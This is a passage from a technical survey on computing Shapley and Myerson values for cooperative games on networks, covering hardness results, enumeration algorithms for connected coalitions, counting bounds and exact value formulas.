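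With two colours, the proof counts connected pairs with one node of each colour. A single helper node linked to every node connects all the pairs. Two helper nodes, each linked to one colour, connect only the pairs that already have a link. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the number of independent pairs. For larger k, there is one count for each way of dividing the k colours into groups, and solving a system of linear equations gives the number of independent sets. Ten colours need 115,975 equations, but this number depends only on k. A final calculation over all subsets of the colours extends the method to networks without colours.

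The problem remains hard on sparse networks. The degeneracy of a network is the smallest number d for which repeatedly removing a node with at most d remaining links can take the network apart completely. Trees have degeneracy 1 and the example network has degeneracy 2. Many real networks have low degeneracy even if a few members have very many links. Counting cliques of a given size is easy on such networks, but Bressan and Roth (2021), in *Exact and Approximate Pattern Counting in Degenerate Graphs*, proved that counting connected sets of k nodes remains #W[1]-hard even if the running time may depend in any way on both k and d.

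Counting all connected coalitions is hard on sparse networks too. When each extra node in the 2013 construction is linked only to its original node, the enlarged network has degeneracy at most 2.

### Estimating the counts

Exact counts are hard to compute, but Jerrum and Meeks also showed how to estimate the number of connected sets of k nodes efficiently. For any chosen margin of error and probability of failure, the running time of their randomised method is some function of k times a polynomial in the size of the network and the required precision.

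The method relies on every connected set containing a tree that joins all its members. It colours the network with k colours in many ways, chosen so that every set of k nodes gets k different colours in at least one colouring. For each colouring and each possible tree on the colours, it counts the sets that contain that tree with the right colours. It can do this exactly and quickly, but it may count the same set for several trees and colourings.

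Random sampling corrects for the repetition. Ignoring colours, the example network has five trees with three nodes: three on {1,2,3}, one on {1,3,4} and one on {2,3,4}. Picking one of the five at random and recording 1 divided by the number of trees on the same three nodes gives 3/5 on average. Multiplying by 5 gives the correct count, 3. The method estimates this average from random samples.

The guarantee is mainly theoretical. There are 100 million possible trees at k = 10, and the Shapley value needs the counts for every size up to n, so the factor f(k) becomes enormous. Even with accurate counts, the ranking of players could be wrong. If each count were within 1% of the truth, a player's value could be off by up to 0.02, because each of the two sums in the formula is at most 1. Player 4's true value is 0, but its two sums are both 3/4, so its estimate could be anywhere from −0.015 to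 0.015.

The 2013 proof does not rule out good estimates, because both halves of the proof rely on exact numbers. A network of ten nodes, all linked to each other, has about 34.5 trillion connected spanning subgraphs. An estimate of the number of coalitions in the enlarged network that is accurate to within 1% would give this figure only to within about 1%, which is too imprecise to recover the exact count.

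### Favourable networks

Some networks allow fast exact methods. *Node-Reliability*, by Liu, Kooij and Van Mieghem (2025), gives a short formula for the reliability of a clique with one outsider attached to a single member. The example network is the smallest interesting case. *Computing Residual Connectedness Reliability for Restricted Networks*, by Colbourn, Satyanarayana and colleagues (1993), studies larger families. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for trees and for series-parallel networks, which consist of pieces joined end to end or side by side.

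Tittmann and colleagues extended this to all networks whose treewidth is below a fixed bound. They counted coalitions jointly by size and number of connected parts, but warned that the general theorems behind their result involve constants too large for practical use. On other networks, the algorithm in the 2013 paper reduces the work by visiting only the connected coalitions.

### The Myerson value

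The 2013 proof does not apply to the Myerson value, because an isolated player's Myerson value is its own worth, which does not depend on the rest of the network. The voting game on a star in an earlier section is hard for a different reason, because the votes have many digits.

The network alone can make the Myerson value hard to compute, even in a game with only one nonzero dividend. Suppose there are two groups of players, L and R, with any links between the groups but none within them. Player s is linked to everyone in L, and player t is linked to everyone in R. A coalition is worth 1 if it contains both s and t, and 0 otherwise. Without the network, s and t would each receive 1/2.

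On the network, s and t can reach each other only through a member of L and a member of R who are linked. A coalition that contains s and t is therefore worth 0 exactly when its other members form an independent set, so player s's Myerson value depends on the number of independent sets of each size. To separate the sizes, the proof adds m more players linked only to s and requires all of them for a worth of 1. This changes the weights, and the values for different m give a system of equations that determines the number of independent sets of each size.

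Counting independent sets is #P-hard even in bipartite graphs, so computing the Myerson value is #P-hard as well. The difficulty comes from the many overlapping routes between the nodes s and t.

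## Listing the connected coalitions, and how long the list is, 1996 to 2026

No fast method is likely to count the connected coalitions of every network, but a program can list them one at a time without visiting any disconnected ones. This leaves 12 of 15 coalitions on the example network, and 465 of more than a billion on a chain of 30 players. The running time is the length of the list multiplied by the work per coalition. The shape of the network determines the length of the list, and most of the algorithms reduce the work per coalition.

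### Why simple growth repeats itself

The obvious method starts from a single player and keeps adding neighbours. It finds every connected coalition, because any connected coalition of two or more players has a member who can leave without disconnecting the rest. Removing such members one by one until one player remains, then reversing the order, gives a way to build the coalition by adding neighbours.

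But there are usually several such orders, and the program follows all of them. On the example network, it reaches {1,2,3} in six ways, {1,3,4} in four, since player 3 cannot come last, and the full coalition in 14. Altogether it makes 40 visits to 12 coalitions. If all n players are linked to each other, it reaches the full coalition n! times.

Storing every coalition and skipping the ones already seen would stop the repeats, but it takes a lot of memory. A star of 30 players has about 537 million connected coalitions, which fill 4.3 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Letting each search add only players with higher numbers than its starting player removes only some of the repeats. The program then finds {1,2,3} only from player 1, but still finds it twice, once by adding player 2 first and once by adding player 3 first.

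### Reverse search

David Avis and Komei Fukuda introduced reverse search in 1996 as a general listing method and applied it to connected coalitions, among other problems. The method gives every coalition a single parent by a fixed rule, for example by removing the highest-numbered member whose removal leaves the rest connected. If the network is a line joining players 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, the parent of {1,2,3,4} is {1,2,3}, whose parent is {1,2}, whose parent is {1}.

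The program follows these steps backwards. It adds each neighbour to the current coalition in turn, works out the parent of the result, and continues only if that parent is the current coalition. From {1,3}, adding player 4 gives {1,3,4}, whose parent is {1,3}, so the search continues from there. Adding player 2 gives {1,2,3}, whose parent is {1,2}, so the program drops it and finds it later from {1,2}.

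Each coalition has only one parent, so the program visits it once and does not have to store the others. However, it spends some work on additions that it rejects. Starting from the four single players of the example network, it tries 18 additions and keeps 8.

### Growing in layers

Guido Moerkotte and Thomas Neumann developed another method in 2006 for planning database queries. A query that combines several tables corresponds to a network, with the tables as players and the conditions that match them as links. The planner examines every connected group of tables to find an efficient order for combining them.

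Their method is a breadth-first search that adds any non-empty group of new neighbours at once, then forbids all the neighbours it has seen, including those it left out. From player 1 the neighbours are 2 and 3, so the next coalitions are {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}. Player 4 is a new neighbour of the two coalitions that contain player 3, and adding it gives {1,3,4} and {1,2,3,4}. The coalition {1,2} cannot grow, because player 3 is now forbidden. Each later search leaves out the players that earlier searches started from. The search from player 2 finds {2}, {2,3} and {2,3,4}, the search from player 3 finds {3} and {3,4}, and the search from player 4 finds {4}.

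No coalition appears twice, because there is only one way to sort its members into layers by their distance from the starting player inside the coalition.

### Adding or forbidding one player at a time

Skibski and colleagues proposed a depth-first method in 2014. Whenever the search reaches a new player, it splits into two branches, one that adds the player to the coalition and one that permanently excludes the player. The search follows the newest member's links as deep as it can before it returns to earlier members. When no member has an undecided neighbour left, the coalition is complete and the program prints it.

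The program starts with the players who have the most links, because this order took fewer steps in tests. Finding the best order remains an open problem. On the example network, the order is 3, 1, 2, 4. The program excludes each starting player from all later searches.

| Starting player | Forbidden at the start | Decisions | Coalition printed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | nobody | add 1, add 2, add 4 | {1,2,3,4} |
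| 3 | nobody | add 1, add 2, forbid 4 | {1,2,3} |
| 3 | nobody | add 1, forbid 2, add 4 | {1,3,4} |
| 3 | nobody | add 1, forbid 2, forbid 4 | {1,3} |
| 3 | nobody | forbid 1, add 2, add 4 | {2,3,4} |
| 3 | nobody | forbid 1, add 2, forbid 4 | {2,3} |
| 3 | nobody | forbid 1, forbid 2, add 4 | {3,4} |
| 3 | nobody | forbid 1, forbid 2, forbid 4 | {3} |
| 1 | 3 | add 2 | {1,2} |
| 1 | 3 | forbid 2 | {1} |
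| 2 | 1 and 3 | none | {2} |
| 4 | 1, 2 and 3 | none | {4} |

Each of the 12 coalitions appears once. Two coalitions with the same starting player must differ in some decision, and the search puts them on separate branches at that decision.

Line 10 of the printed pseudocode contains an error. It should add player u to the coalition S and pass on the result, but it passes on {u} alone. A program that followed the line literally would drop player 3 when it added player 1, then add player 3 again and drop player 1, and alternate between the two for ever. The paper's version of the Moerkotte–Neumann method would also run for ever, because its loop over groups of neighbours does not exclude the empty group, and adding that group produces the same coalition again.

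Forbidding a player after trying them was already in use outside game theory. Sebastian Wernicke's 2006 procedure, which biologists use to find small patterns that are unusually common in a network, also rules out each neighbour once it has explored the coalitions containing that neighbour. It stops at coalitions of a chosen size.

### The 2014 speed test

Skibski and colleagues compared their depth-first method only with Moerkotte and Neumann's breadth-first method. They generated scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many links, 500 for each size from 20 to 30 players. The depth-first method was about 2.4 times as fast at every size. With 30 players it took 67 seconds on average, and the breadth-first method took 161.

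They also worked out how often each method examines a link when all n players are linked to each other:

$$\text{breadth-first: } 2^{n-1}(n^2-3n+2)+(n-1),\qquad \text{depth-first: } 2^{n-2}(n^2-n+4)-(n+1)$$

For 30 players this is about 436 billion examinations against 235 billion, a ratio of 1.86, which approaches 2 as n grows. The breadth-first formula omits the n(n − 1) examinations made in the n starting calls, only 870 for 30 players.

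When each extra player nearly doubles the list, a 2.4-fold speed-up allows only about one more player in the same time. The depth-first method can still take a number of steps proportional to the number of links for each coalition it prints.

### Delay

Computer scientists usually judge a listing algorithm by its delay, the longest time between one output and the next. *Design of Polynomial-delay Enumeration Algorithms in Transitive Systems* (Haraguchi and Nagamochi, 2020) also limits the time before the first output and after the last. An algorithm has polynomial delay if a polynomial in the input size bounds all these times. A weaker standard, output-polynomial time, only requires the total time to be polynomial in the combined size of the input and output, so the program may run for a long time without printing anything.

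Computing exact Shapley or Myerson values requires the whole list, so a single long pause between coalitions does no harm. A bound on the delay is still useful because the total time is at most the delay multiplied by the length of the list, plus the time before the first coalition and after the last.

The reverse search of Avis and Fukuda has a delay proportional to n × m, where m is the number of links. *A linear delay algorithm for enumerating all connected induced subgraphs* (Alokshiya, Salem and Abed, 2019) presents a reverse search with a stricter rule for which coalitions to try next and a delay proportional to n. *Enumerating Connected Induced Subgraphs* (Komusiewicz and Sommer, 2020) gives an algorithm that lists all connected coalitions of up to k players with a delay proportional to k + d, where d is the largest number of links any player has.

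A search that prints every coalition as soon as it forms may have to retrace many steps after the largest one before it finds a new one. Komusiewicz and Sommer avoid these long pauses by printing coalitions with an odd number of players when the search first reaches them and those with an even number when it backtracks from them, so the next output is never more than a few steps away.

Takeaki Uno showed that the average time to list each connected coalition can be constant, whatever the size of the network, if the time needed to write out the coalitions is not counted. This is possible because consecutive coalitions can differ in only a few players. A program that calculates values has to do more with each coalition than note who joined or left, so it is unlikely to run quite as fast.

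### Coalitions of exactly k players

Much of the later work is about listing only the connected coalitions with exactly k players. Generating all the smaller ones and discarding them can be extremely slow. If 30 players are all linked to each other, there are only 30 coalitions of size 29, but more than a billion smaller ones.

Elbassioni (2014) gave the first algorithm with polynomial delay for this problem, in *A Polynomial Delay Algorithm for Generating Connected Induced Subgraphs*. The algorithm treats each coalition of size k as a node in a much larger network, and links two coalitions if exchanging one player turns one into the other. If the players' network is connected, any coalition can be turned into any other with at most n − k exchanges. In the example network, any two of the three connected coalitions of size 3 are one exchange apart.

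A program that stores every coalition it has seen can explore this larger network. To save that memory, Elbassioni gives each coalition a parent, as in reverse search. The players must first be numbered in the order of a depth-first search, because with other numberings a coalition's neighbours can all come later in the order, which leaves it without a parent.

Wang, Xiao and Casseau (2021), in *Algorithms with improved delay for enumerating connected induced subgraphs*, allow only exchanges in which the remaining k − 1 players stay connected, so the program doesn't have to look for a newcomer who reconnects separate pieces. Two of their three algorithms improve on the delay of Komusiewicz and Sommer, but only for large k and with memory that can grow exponentially. In a network of 100 players with at most 10 links each, one of them has the better bound only when k is at least 91.

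Komusiewicz and Sommer instead added a stopping rule to Wernicke's procedure. Each branch of that search can use fewer players than the one before it, so if one branch contains no coalition of size k, the branches after it contain none either, and the program can skip them. It may still search one failed branch each time it steps back.

The algorithm in *An algorithm with a delay of O(kΔ) for enumerating connected induced subgraphs* (Xiao, Mao and Wang, 2024) avoids this by reversing the order in which players become available. (The Δ in the title is the d used here, and the O means "at most proportional to".) On the example network, suppose the program is listing the coalitions of size 3 that contain player 3. Wernicke's procedure first finds those with player 1, then those with player 2 but not player 1, and finally fails with player 4, because players 1 and 2 are both forbidden by then.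 The new algorithm starts with players 2 and 4 forbidden, so adding player 1 gives no coalition of size 3. It then adds player 2 with player 1 allowed, and finds {1,2,3}. Last, it adds player 4 with both others allowed, and finds {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. Failures can only come before the first success, and a record of the players already searched keeps the time spent on them short.

The table shows the delays, without constant factors, for a network of 100 players with 10 links each. The first three rows are for listing coalitions of every size, and the others are for listing only those of size 50.

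| Method | Coalitions listed | Delay proportional to | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avis and Fukuda | every size | n × m | 50,000 |
| Alokshiya and colleagues | every size | n | 100 |
| Komusiewicz and Sommer | every size | n + d | 110 |
| Elbassioni, little memory | exactly k | (k × min(n − k, kd))² × (d + log k) | about 100 million |
| Wang and colleagues, much memory | exactly k | k × min(n − k, kd) × n | 250,000 |
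| Komusiewicz and Sommer | exactly k | k² × d | 25,000 |
| Xiao and colleagues | exactly k | k × d | 500 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and the ranking by speed can be quite different in practice. Komusiewicz and Sommer timed several algorithms on 30 real networks with 27 to 540,486 players and on 20 random ones, allowing ten minutes for each case. For sizes 3 to 10, the version of Elbassioni's exchange method that stores every coalition was about 40 times slower than the simple methods, and the version that uses parents was about five times slower still. Yet plain versions of the simple methods do not guarantee polynomial delay. The four simple methods differed little, and the best of them solved only 130 of the 400 cases.

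For coalitions that leave out only one to three players, the simple methods without the stopping rules solved 3 of 150 cases, while the best version with them solved 69. Wang and Xiao (2021), in *Novel Algorithms for Efficient Mining of Connected Induced Subgraphs*, gained another factor of ten on large coalitions with a method that starts from the whole network and removes players.

Alokshiya and colleagues reported that their method was several times faster than earlier methods for listing coalitions of every size. Komusiewicz and Sommer listed all coalitions of up to 10 players and found it the fastest on medium-sized networks (62 seconds on average, against 69 for Wernicke's procedure) but the slowest on large ones (159 against 142). The two tests covered different coalition sizes, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

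The Shapley and Myerson values need coalitions of every size, so progress on listing those of a single size helps little. A better method for listing all the connected coalitions can reduce only the work per coalition, by a factor of perhaps a few hundred at most for small networks. The list can be a million times longer on one network than on another with the same number of players.

### From 465 coalitions to a billion

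For four simple shapes, an argument of a line or two gives the number of connected coalitions.

In a chain of n players, a connected coalition is an unbroken run of players, determined by its first and last members. These can be the same player, so there are n(n + 1)/2 connected coalitions.

In a ring, a connected coalition that leaves out at least one player is an arc. Any of the n players can be the first going clockwise, and the arc can have any length from 1 to n − 1, so there are n(n − 1) arcs. Adding the full ring gives n(n − 1) + 1 connected coalitions.

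In a star, the hub forms a connected coalition with any subset of the n − 1 leaves, which gives 2^(n−1) coalitions. Without the hub, only single leaves are connected, so the total is 2^(n−1) + n − 1.

If all players are linked to each other, every non-empty coalition is connected, and there are 2^n − 1.

For four players these formulas give 10, 13, 11 and 15. The example network is a star with an extra link between players 1 and 2, which connects one more coalition, for a total of 12. The table compares the counts for these shapes and three others, discussed below, with 30 players.

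| Network of 30 players | Links | Connected coalitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 29 | 465 |
| Two triangles joined by a chain | 31 | 522 |
| Ring | 30 | 871 |
| Comb: a chain of 15, each with one further contact | 29 | 131,053 |
| Ladder: two chains of 15 with a rung at each step | 43 | 1,940,416 |
| Star | 29 | 536,870,941 |
| Everyone linked | 435 | 1,073,741,823 |

A program that processes a million coalitions a second needs 2 seconds for the ladder and 9 minutes for the star. With 60 players, the ladder takes about 12 days and the star more than 18,000 years, while a chain still takes a few thousandths of a second.

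The number of links is a poor guide to these times. The star has as few links as a connected network can have, and yet half as many connected coalitions as the network with every possible link. Dossou-Olory (2026), in *Bicyclic Graphs with the Smallest and Largest Numbers of Connected Sets*, shows how wide the range can be when the number of links is fixed. The paper studies connected networks with exactly one more link than players, which therefore have two or three cycles. With more than five players, the fewest connected coalitions occur only when two triangles sit at the ends of a chain, and their number is

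$$\frac{(n+6)(n-1)}{2}$$

A connected network with n ≥ 8 players and n + 1 links has the most connected coalitions when one hub is linked to everyone and the other two links join three of the remaining players in a row. The number is then 2^(n−1) + n + 2. For 30 players with 31 links, the list has between 522 and 536,870,944 entries.

### Hubs and the largest number of links

A player and any subset of their contacts form a connected coalition. A player with d links therefore belongs to at least 2^d connected coalitions, so a single player with many links is enough to make the list long.

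In the Bali bombing network, Samudra had contact with everyone in the 17-person cell except Feri. A coalition that includes Samudra is disconnected only if it also includes Feri and none of Feri's six contacts, which is true of 512 coalitions. The other 65,024 coalitions with Samudra are connected, and they make up almost half of all 131,071 non-empty coalitions. Visiting only the connected coalitions therefore skips at most slightly more than half of the coalitions that brute force visits. Listing is poorly suited to covert networks held together by a single organiser.

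A limit on the number of links per player helps less than one might expect. If a connected coalition has at least two members, each member must have a neighbour in it. Of the 2^(d+1) ways to choose from a player and their d contacts, one therefore cannot occur: the player without any of the contacts. In 2012 Andreas Björklund and colleagues used a general counting inequality to turn this small local saving into a bound for the whole network. If no player has more than d links, the number of connected coalitions is at most

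$$\beta^n+n,\qquad \beta=\left(2^{d+1}-1\right)^{1/(d+1)}$$

For d = 3, β is about 1.968, so the bound for 30 players is about 662 million, or 62% of all coalitions. In 2018 Kustaa Kangas and colleagues lowered the bound on the growth rate for d = 3 to 1.9351 per player. They also showed that no bound can be lower than 1.5537, since ladders reach that rate. The upper bounds guarantee that the list grows more slowly than 2^n, but they are too loose to predict how long a particular network will take.

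Much better bounds exist for small coalitions. Komusiewicz and Sommer cite a result of Bollobás that a player belongs to at most (e(d − 1))^(k−1) connected coalitions of size k, where d is the maximum number of links per player and e is about 2.718. If d is 4, that is about 4,400 coalitions of size 5, however large the network is. This is why searches for small patterns work on networks of hundreds of thousands of nodes. The bound does not help with the Shapley value, because that also depends on the large coalitions.

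### Networks with a short list

In 2014 Edith Elkind characterised the families of networks that have polynomially many connected coalitions. She also showed that many standard questions about cooperative games on these networks can be answered in time polynomial in the number of connected coalitions.

If a tree made of some of the network's links reaches all n players, and L of them have only one link in the tree, then any set of those L players can leave without disconnecting the rest. The network therefore has at least 2^L connected coalitions. This number can be polynomial in n only if L grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

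In the other direction, suppose the network consists of c long chains that meet at a few junctions. Within each chain, a connected coalition can contain one unbroken run or a piece at each end, so there are at most about n² possibilities per chain. With j junctions, there are at most about 2^j × n^(2c) connected coalitions, which is polynomial in n if c and j are fixed. If no such tree has more than a fixed number of end players, the network consists of a limited number of chains, so the two arguments apply to much the same networks.

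The comb in the table falls outside this class even though it has no cycles and nobody has more than three links. Its 15 extra contacts can each join or stay out independently, so each further pair of players doubles the list. Real contact networks usually include many people with only one or two contacts, so few have polynomially short lists.

### Grids

Counts are also known for some regular networks, and a ladder is the easiest to work through. A connected coalition contains one or both players of each step it uses. If it contains one player of a step and continues to the next, it must include the player on the same side there, with or without the other. If it contains both, it can continue with either player or both. The numbers of connected coalitions that cover exactly 1, 2, 3 and 4 given consecutive steps are therefore 3, 7, 17 and 41, and each number is twice the previous one plus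 the one before that. Multiplying each number in this sequence by the number of places where that many consecutive steps fit on the ladder, then adding the products, gives the 1,940,416 for 15 steps.

In 2020 Andrew Vince published formulas for ladders and asked for a formula for square grids. A grid with three rows is already harder than a ladder, because a column can contain the top and bottom players without the middle one, and whether those two are connected then depends on other columns.

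Ma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A sharp upper bound for the number of connected sets*, first link all players within each column to each other, so that only the number of players in a column matters. On a grid of three rows and three columns, 7 coalitions lie within each column, 37 span each pair of neighbouring columns, and 205 span all three. The total is 3 × 7 + 2 × 37 + 205 = 300. They then subtract the 82 coalitions that are connected only through the added links, which leaves 218 connected coalitions out of 511 on the original grid.

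Their method finds all the coalitions to subtract when a grid has three or four rows, so it gives exact formulas for such grids of any length. With five or more rows it can miss some, so it gives only an upper bound, and Vince's question about square grids remains open. Such formulas let someone computing Shapley values judge in advance whether listing the coalitions is practical. They do not replace the listing, because a game may assign a different worth to every coalition.

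### The average size of a connected coalition

The time needed to process a coalition also depends on its size, since a program has to look at its members' links. In a chain, connected coalitions have (n + 2)/3 members on average. John Haslegrave and Vince independently proved that this is the smallest average for any connected network with n players, and that only chains have an average this small. If everyone is linked to everyone else, the average is slightly above n/2. In the four-player example network it is 25/12, also just above half the players.

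Vince conjectured that the average size of a connected coalition is at least n/2 in every connected network of n players where each player has at least three links. Haslegrave showed that the average approaches n/2 as the smallest number of links per player grows, and Vince proved a lower bound of 2n/5 for networks without a cut vertex. Chen and Ma then proved the full conjecture in *A proof of Vince's conjecture on the average order* (October 2026).

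They add up, over all connected coalitions, the number of members minus the number of players left out:

$$F=\sum_{U\text{ connected}}\bigl(2|U|-n\bigr)$$

The average is above n/2 exactly when F is positive. Chen and Ma prove that F is at least n if every player has three or more links, and that it equals n only if everyone is linked to everyone else.

For networks without a cut vertex, the proof shows that there is always a link whose two players can be merged into one without creating a cut vertex, and that the merger lowers F by at least 1. After n − 3 mergers, the network is a triangle, where F is 3, so F was at least n in the original network. This part of the proof does not need three links per player, and F also equals n in a ring, where each player has two.

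Networks with a cut vertex are harder because removing a player can leave others with fewer than three links. This problem had blocked earlier attempts. Chen and Ma split the network at the cut vertex and add a new player to each part, so that everyone again has at least three links and the argument can continue on the smaller networks. In this case F is at least 2n.

The result matters little for running time. The average size always lies between about n/3 and n, so it changes the number of members a program has to look at per coalition by a factor of three at most. For 30 players, the average is 10.7 on a chain and 15 when everyone is linked, while the number of connected coalitions rises from 465 to more than a billion.

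## Exact values from the list, 2013 to 2020

Listing the connected coalitions is not enough to compute the values, because disconnected coalitions affect them too. In the connectivity game on the example network, player 3 raises the worth of {1,2,4} from 0 to the worth of all four players, but a program that visits only connected coalitions never reaches {1,2,4}. In 2013 Michalak and colleagues solved this problem with an algorithm they called FasterSVCG, which works for any connectivity game in which a disconnected coalition is worth 0 and a connected coalition S has some worth f(S).

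### Charging each contribution to a connected coalition

When player i joins a coalition S, there are four possibilities.

| S before i joins | S with i | Marginal contribution of i | Coalition to charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| connected | connected | f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) | S ∪ {i} |
| disconnected | connected | f(S ∪ {i}) | S ∪ {i} |
| connected | disconnected | −f(S) | S |
| disconnected | disconnected | 0 | none |

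Each of the first three cases involves at least one connected coalition, so the program can record the contribution when it reaches that coalition on the list. For every connected coalition S it does three things:

- It credits each cut vertex of S with f(S), because the rest of S is worth 0 without that player.
- It credits every other member i with f(S) minus the worth of S without i.
- It subtracts f(S) from the total of every outsider who is not a neighbour of S, because that player would disconnect the coalition by joining.

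The program does not change the values of the neighbours of S at this point, because it counts their contribution when it reaches the larger coalition. It multiplies each entry by its Shapley weight, which is (|S| − 1)!(n − |S|)!/n! for members and |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! for outsiders.

Take the example network with squared sizes. At {1,3,4}, which is worth 9, player 3 is a cut vertex and gets 9. Players 1 and 4 each get 9 − 4 = 5, and player 2, a neighbour, gets nothing. At {1}, player 4 loses 1. Collecting all the entries for player 4 gives

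$$\frac14\cdot 1+\frac1{12}(3+5+5)+\frac14\cdot 7-\frac1{12}(1+1+4)=\frac{31}{12}$$

The same procedure gives 83/12 to player 3 and 13/4 to each of players 1 and 2, and the four values add up to 16. Player 3's Myerson value in the same game is 16/3. The connectivity game gives player 3 more because that player receives the whole worth of every coalition that would be disconnected without them.

The slow step is finding the cut vertices. The standard method searches all the players and links of a coalition, and FasterSVCG avoids this search where it can. The program builds each coalition by adding players to a smaller one whose cut vertices it already knows. If a newcomer has a link to only one member, the old cut vertices remain cut vertices and that member becomes one too. A newcomer with links to two or more members closes a cycle, which may let the others bypass an old cut vertex, so the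 program has to run the full search. For example, in the ring where players 1 and 4 are each linked to 2 and 3, player 2 is a cut vertex of {1,2,4}, but no one is a cut vertex once player 3 joins.

Michalak and colleagues timed the program on random networks. A tree of 30 players took about 3 seconds. On scale-free networks of 30 players, built by linking each new player to two existing ones, the program was about 256 times as fast as a brute-force program. It offers no speedup when all players are linked to each other, because every coalition is then connected.

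### Finding cut vertices during the search

The depth-first listing method that Skibski and colleagues published in 2014 can find the cut vertices with little extra computation. The links along which the search adds players form a tree. The starting player is the root, at level 1, and every other player is one level deeper than the player from which the search added it. Because the search goes as deep as it can before it returns, every other link inside the coalition connects a player to someone on that player's path back to the root, so no link joins two separate branches.

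This makes cut vertices easy to recognise. If some player in a branch below player v has a link to a level above v, the branch stays connected to the rest when v leaves. Otherwise, v is a cut vertex. So the program only has to keep track of the level closest to the root that each branch can reach. It updates this level when it meets a link back to an earlier player, and passes it up when it leaves a branch. The root, which has nobody above it, is instead a cut vertex if it has two or more branches.

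Suppose the search on the example network starts at player 1 and adds players 2, 3 and 4 in turn, at levels 2, 3 and 4. Player 4's only link is to player 3, so the branch containing player 4 reaches no higher than player 3, which makes player 3 a cut vertex. Player 3 also has a link to player 1 at level 1, so the branch below player 2 stays connected to player 1 when player 2 is removed. Player 1 is the root and has only one branch, so player 3 is the only cut vertex.

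The search has to check all these links anyway to find new members. In doing so, it also finds the coalition's neighbours, which are the excluded players linked to at least one member.

On random scale-free networks like those in the listing test, the new program was more than five times as fast as FasterSVCG. Faster listing accounts for a factor of two to three, and the rest comes from no longer searching for cut vertices separately. The program can therefore handle about two more players in the same time, compared with one more from faster listing alone. The journal version, *Enumerating Connected Subgraphs and Computing the Myerson and Shapley Values* (Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues, 2019), presents the listing method together with the algorithms for both values.

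### A formula for the Myerson value

For the Myerson value, the program needs no cut vertices at all. Skibski and colleagues derived a formula by looking at what happens when player i arrives in a random order. The players already there form several connected parts, and i has links to some of them, say K₁ to K_j. The arrival merges these parts, and the others keep their worth, so player i adds

$$v(K_1\cup\dots\cup K_j\cup\{i\})-v(K_1)-\dots-v(K_j)$$

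The formula counts how often the worth of each connected coalition S appears in this difference with a plus sign and how often with a minus sign, instead of computing the difference itself.

The worth of S appears with a plus sign if S is the merged part, including i. That happens when the other members of S arrive before i and all the neighbours of S arrive after i. If a neighbour were already there, the merged part would be larger than S. Everyone else can arrive at any time, so only the order of the |S| + |N(S)| players in S and N(S) matters. The first |S| − 1 of them can come in any order, then comes i, and then the neighbours in any order, so the probability is

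$$\frac{(|S|-1)!\,|N(S)|!}{(|S|+|N(S)|)!}$$

The worth of S appears with a minus sign if S is one of the parts that i merges. Player i is then a neighbour of S, all of S arrives before i, and the other neighbours arrive after i. The probability of this is |S|!(|N(S)| − 1)!/(|S| + |N(S)|)!. Adding everything up gives

$$\mu_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,|N(S)|!}{(|S|+|N(S)|)!}\,v(S)-\sum_{S:\,i\in N(S)}\frac{|S|!\,(|N(S)|-1)!}{(|S|+|N(S)|)!}\,v(S)$$

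where both sums run over connected coalitions only. Skibski (2014), in *Shapley Value for Games with Externalities and Games on Graphs*, a doctoral thesis, gives the full proof.

With squared sizes, the entries for player 4 on the example network are:

| Connected coalition | Its neighbours | Weight | Worth | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {4} | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {3,4} | 1, 2 | 1/12 | 4 | 1/3 |
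| {1,3,4} | 2 | 1/12 | 9 | 3/4 |
| {2,3,4} | 1 | 1/12 | 9 | 3/4 |
| {1,2,3,4} | none | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
| {3} | 1, 2, 4 | −1/12 | 1 | −1/12 |
| {1,3} | 2, 4 | −1/12 | 4 | −1/3 |
| {2,3} | 1, 4 | −1/12 | 4 | −1/3 |
| {1,2,3} | 4 | −1/4 | 9 | −9/4 |

The positive products add up to 19/3 and the negative ones to −3, so player 4 receives 10/3, the same value found earlier from marginal contributions and from dividends. The other three connected coalitions, {1}, {2} and {1,2}, are not in the sum because player 4 is neither a member nor a neighbour of any of them.

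*Signed Graph Games*, a 2020 paper discussed below, credits Bilbao (1998) and Elkind (2014) with other formulas that use only connected coalitions.

Splitting the contributions into plus and minus terms works for connectivity games too. Since disconnected coalitions are worth 0, Shapley's formula becomes

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,f(S)-\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,f(S)$$

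with both sums again over connected coalitions. For player 4 and squared sizes this is 73/12 − 42/12 = 31/12, as before. This is the formula behind the 2013 hardness proof, with general worths in place of 1, and it needs neither cut vertices nor neighbours. It also uses each worth once, whereas FasterSVCG and its 2014 successor look up the worth of S again without each member who is not a cut vertex. Much of the effort that went into finding cut vertices quickly was therefore unnecessary for computing the values, though knowing the cut vertices does help to explain why someone ranks high.

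Some of the 256-fold speed-up in the 2013 comparison came from using a slow brute-force program as the baseline. For each disconnected coalition, that program tested every neighbour to see whether adding that player would connect the coalition. A program using the formula could discard the coalition after a single test.

### Why the program cannot skip a coalition

The 2014 algorithm makes no assumptions about the game and treats v as an oracle that returns the worth of a coalition on request. With only this access to v, any algorithm that correctly computes the Myerson values of all the players must query every connected coalition.

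Every connected coalition has a nonzero weight in the values of its members, so a program that skipped one would give wrong values for some game. The same argument appears in the first section for games without a network.

Computing all four values on the example network therefore requires all 12 connected coalitions. Player 4's value alone requires only the nine in the table. In a connectivity game with arbitrary worths, even a single player's value requires all 12, because every connected coalition has a nonzero weight in either the first or the second sum.

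The number of requests therefore cannot be reduced further. The remaining work for each coalition takes a number of steps proportional to the number of links, according to Tarkowski and colleagues, because the program has to find the coalition's neighbours.

The argument above assumes that a program can learn the worths only by querying the oracle. If a formula gives the worths, the program can use it instead of querying every worth. For instance, when a coalition's worth is the sum of its members' weights, n weights determine the whole game, so the argument doesn't rule out a faster method.

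### Thirty-six people and 402 million coalitions

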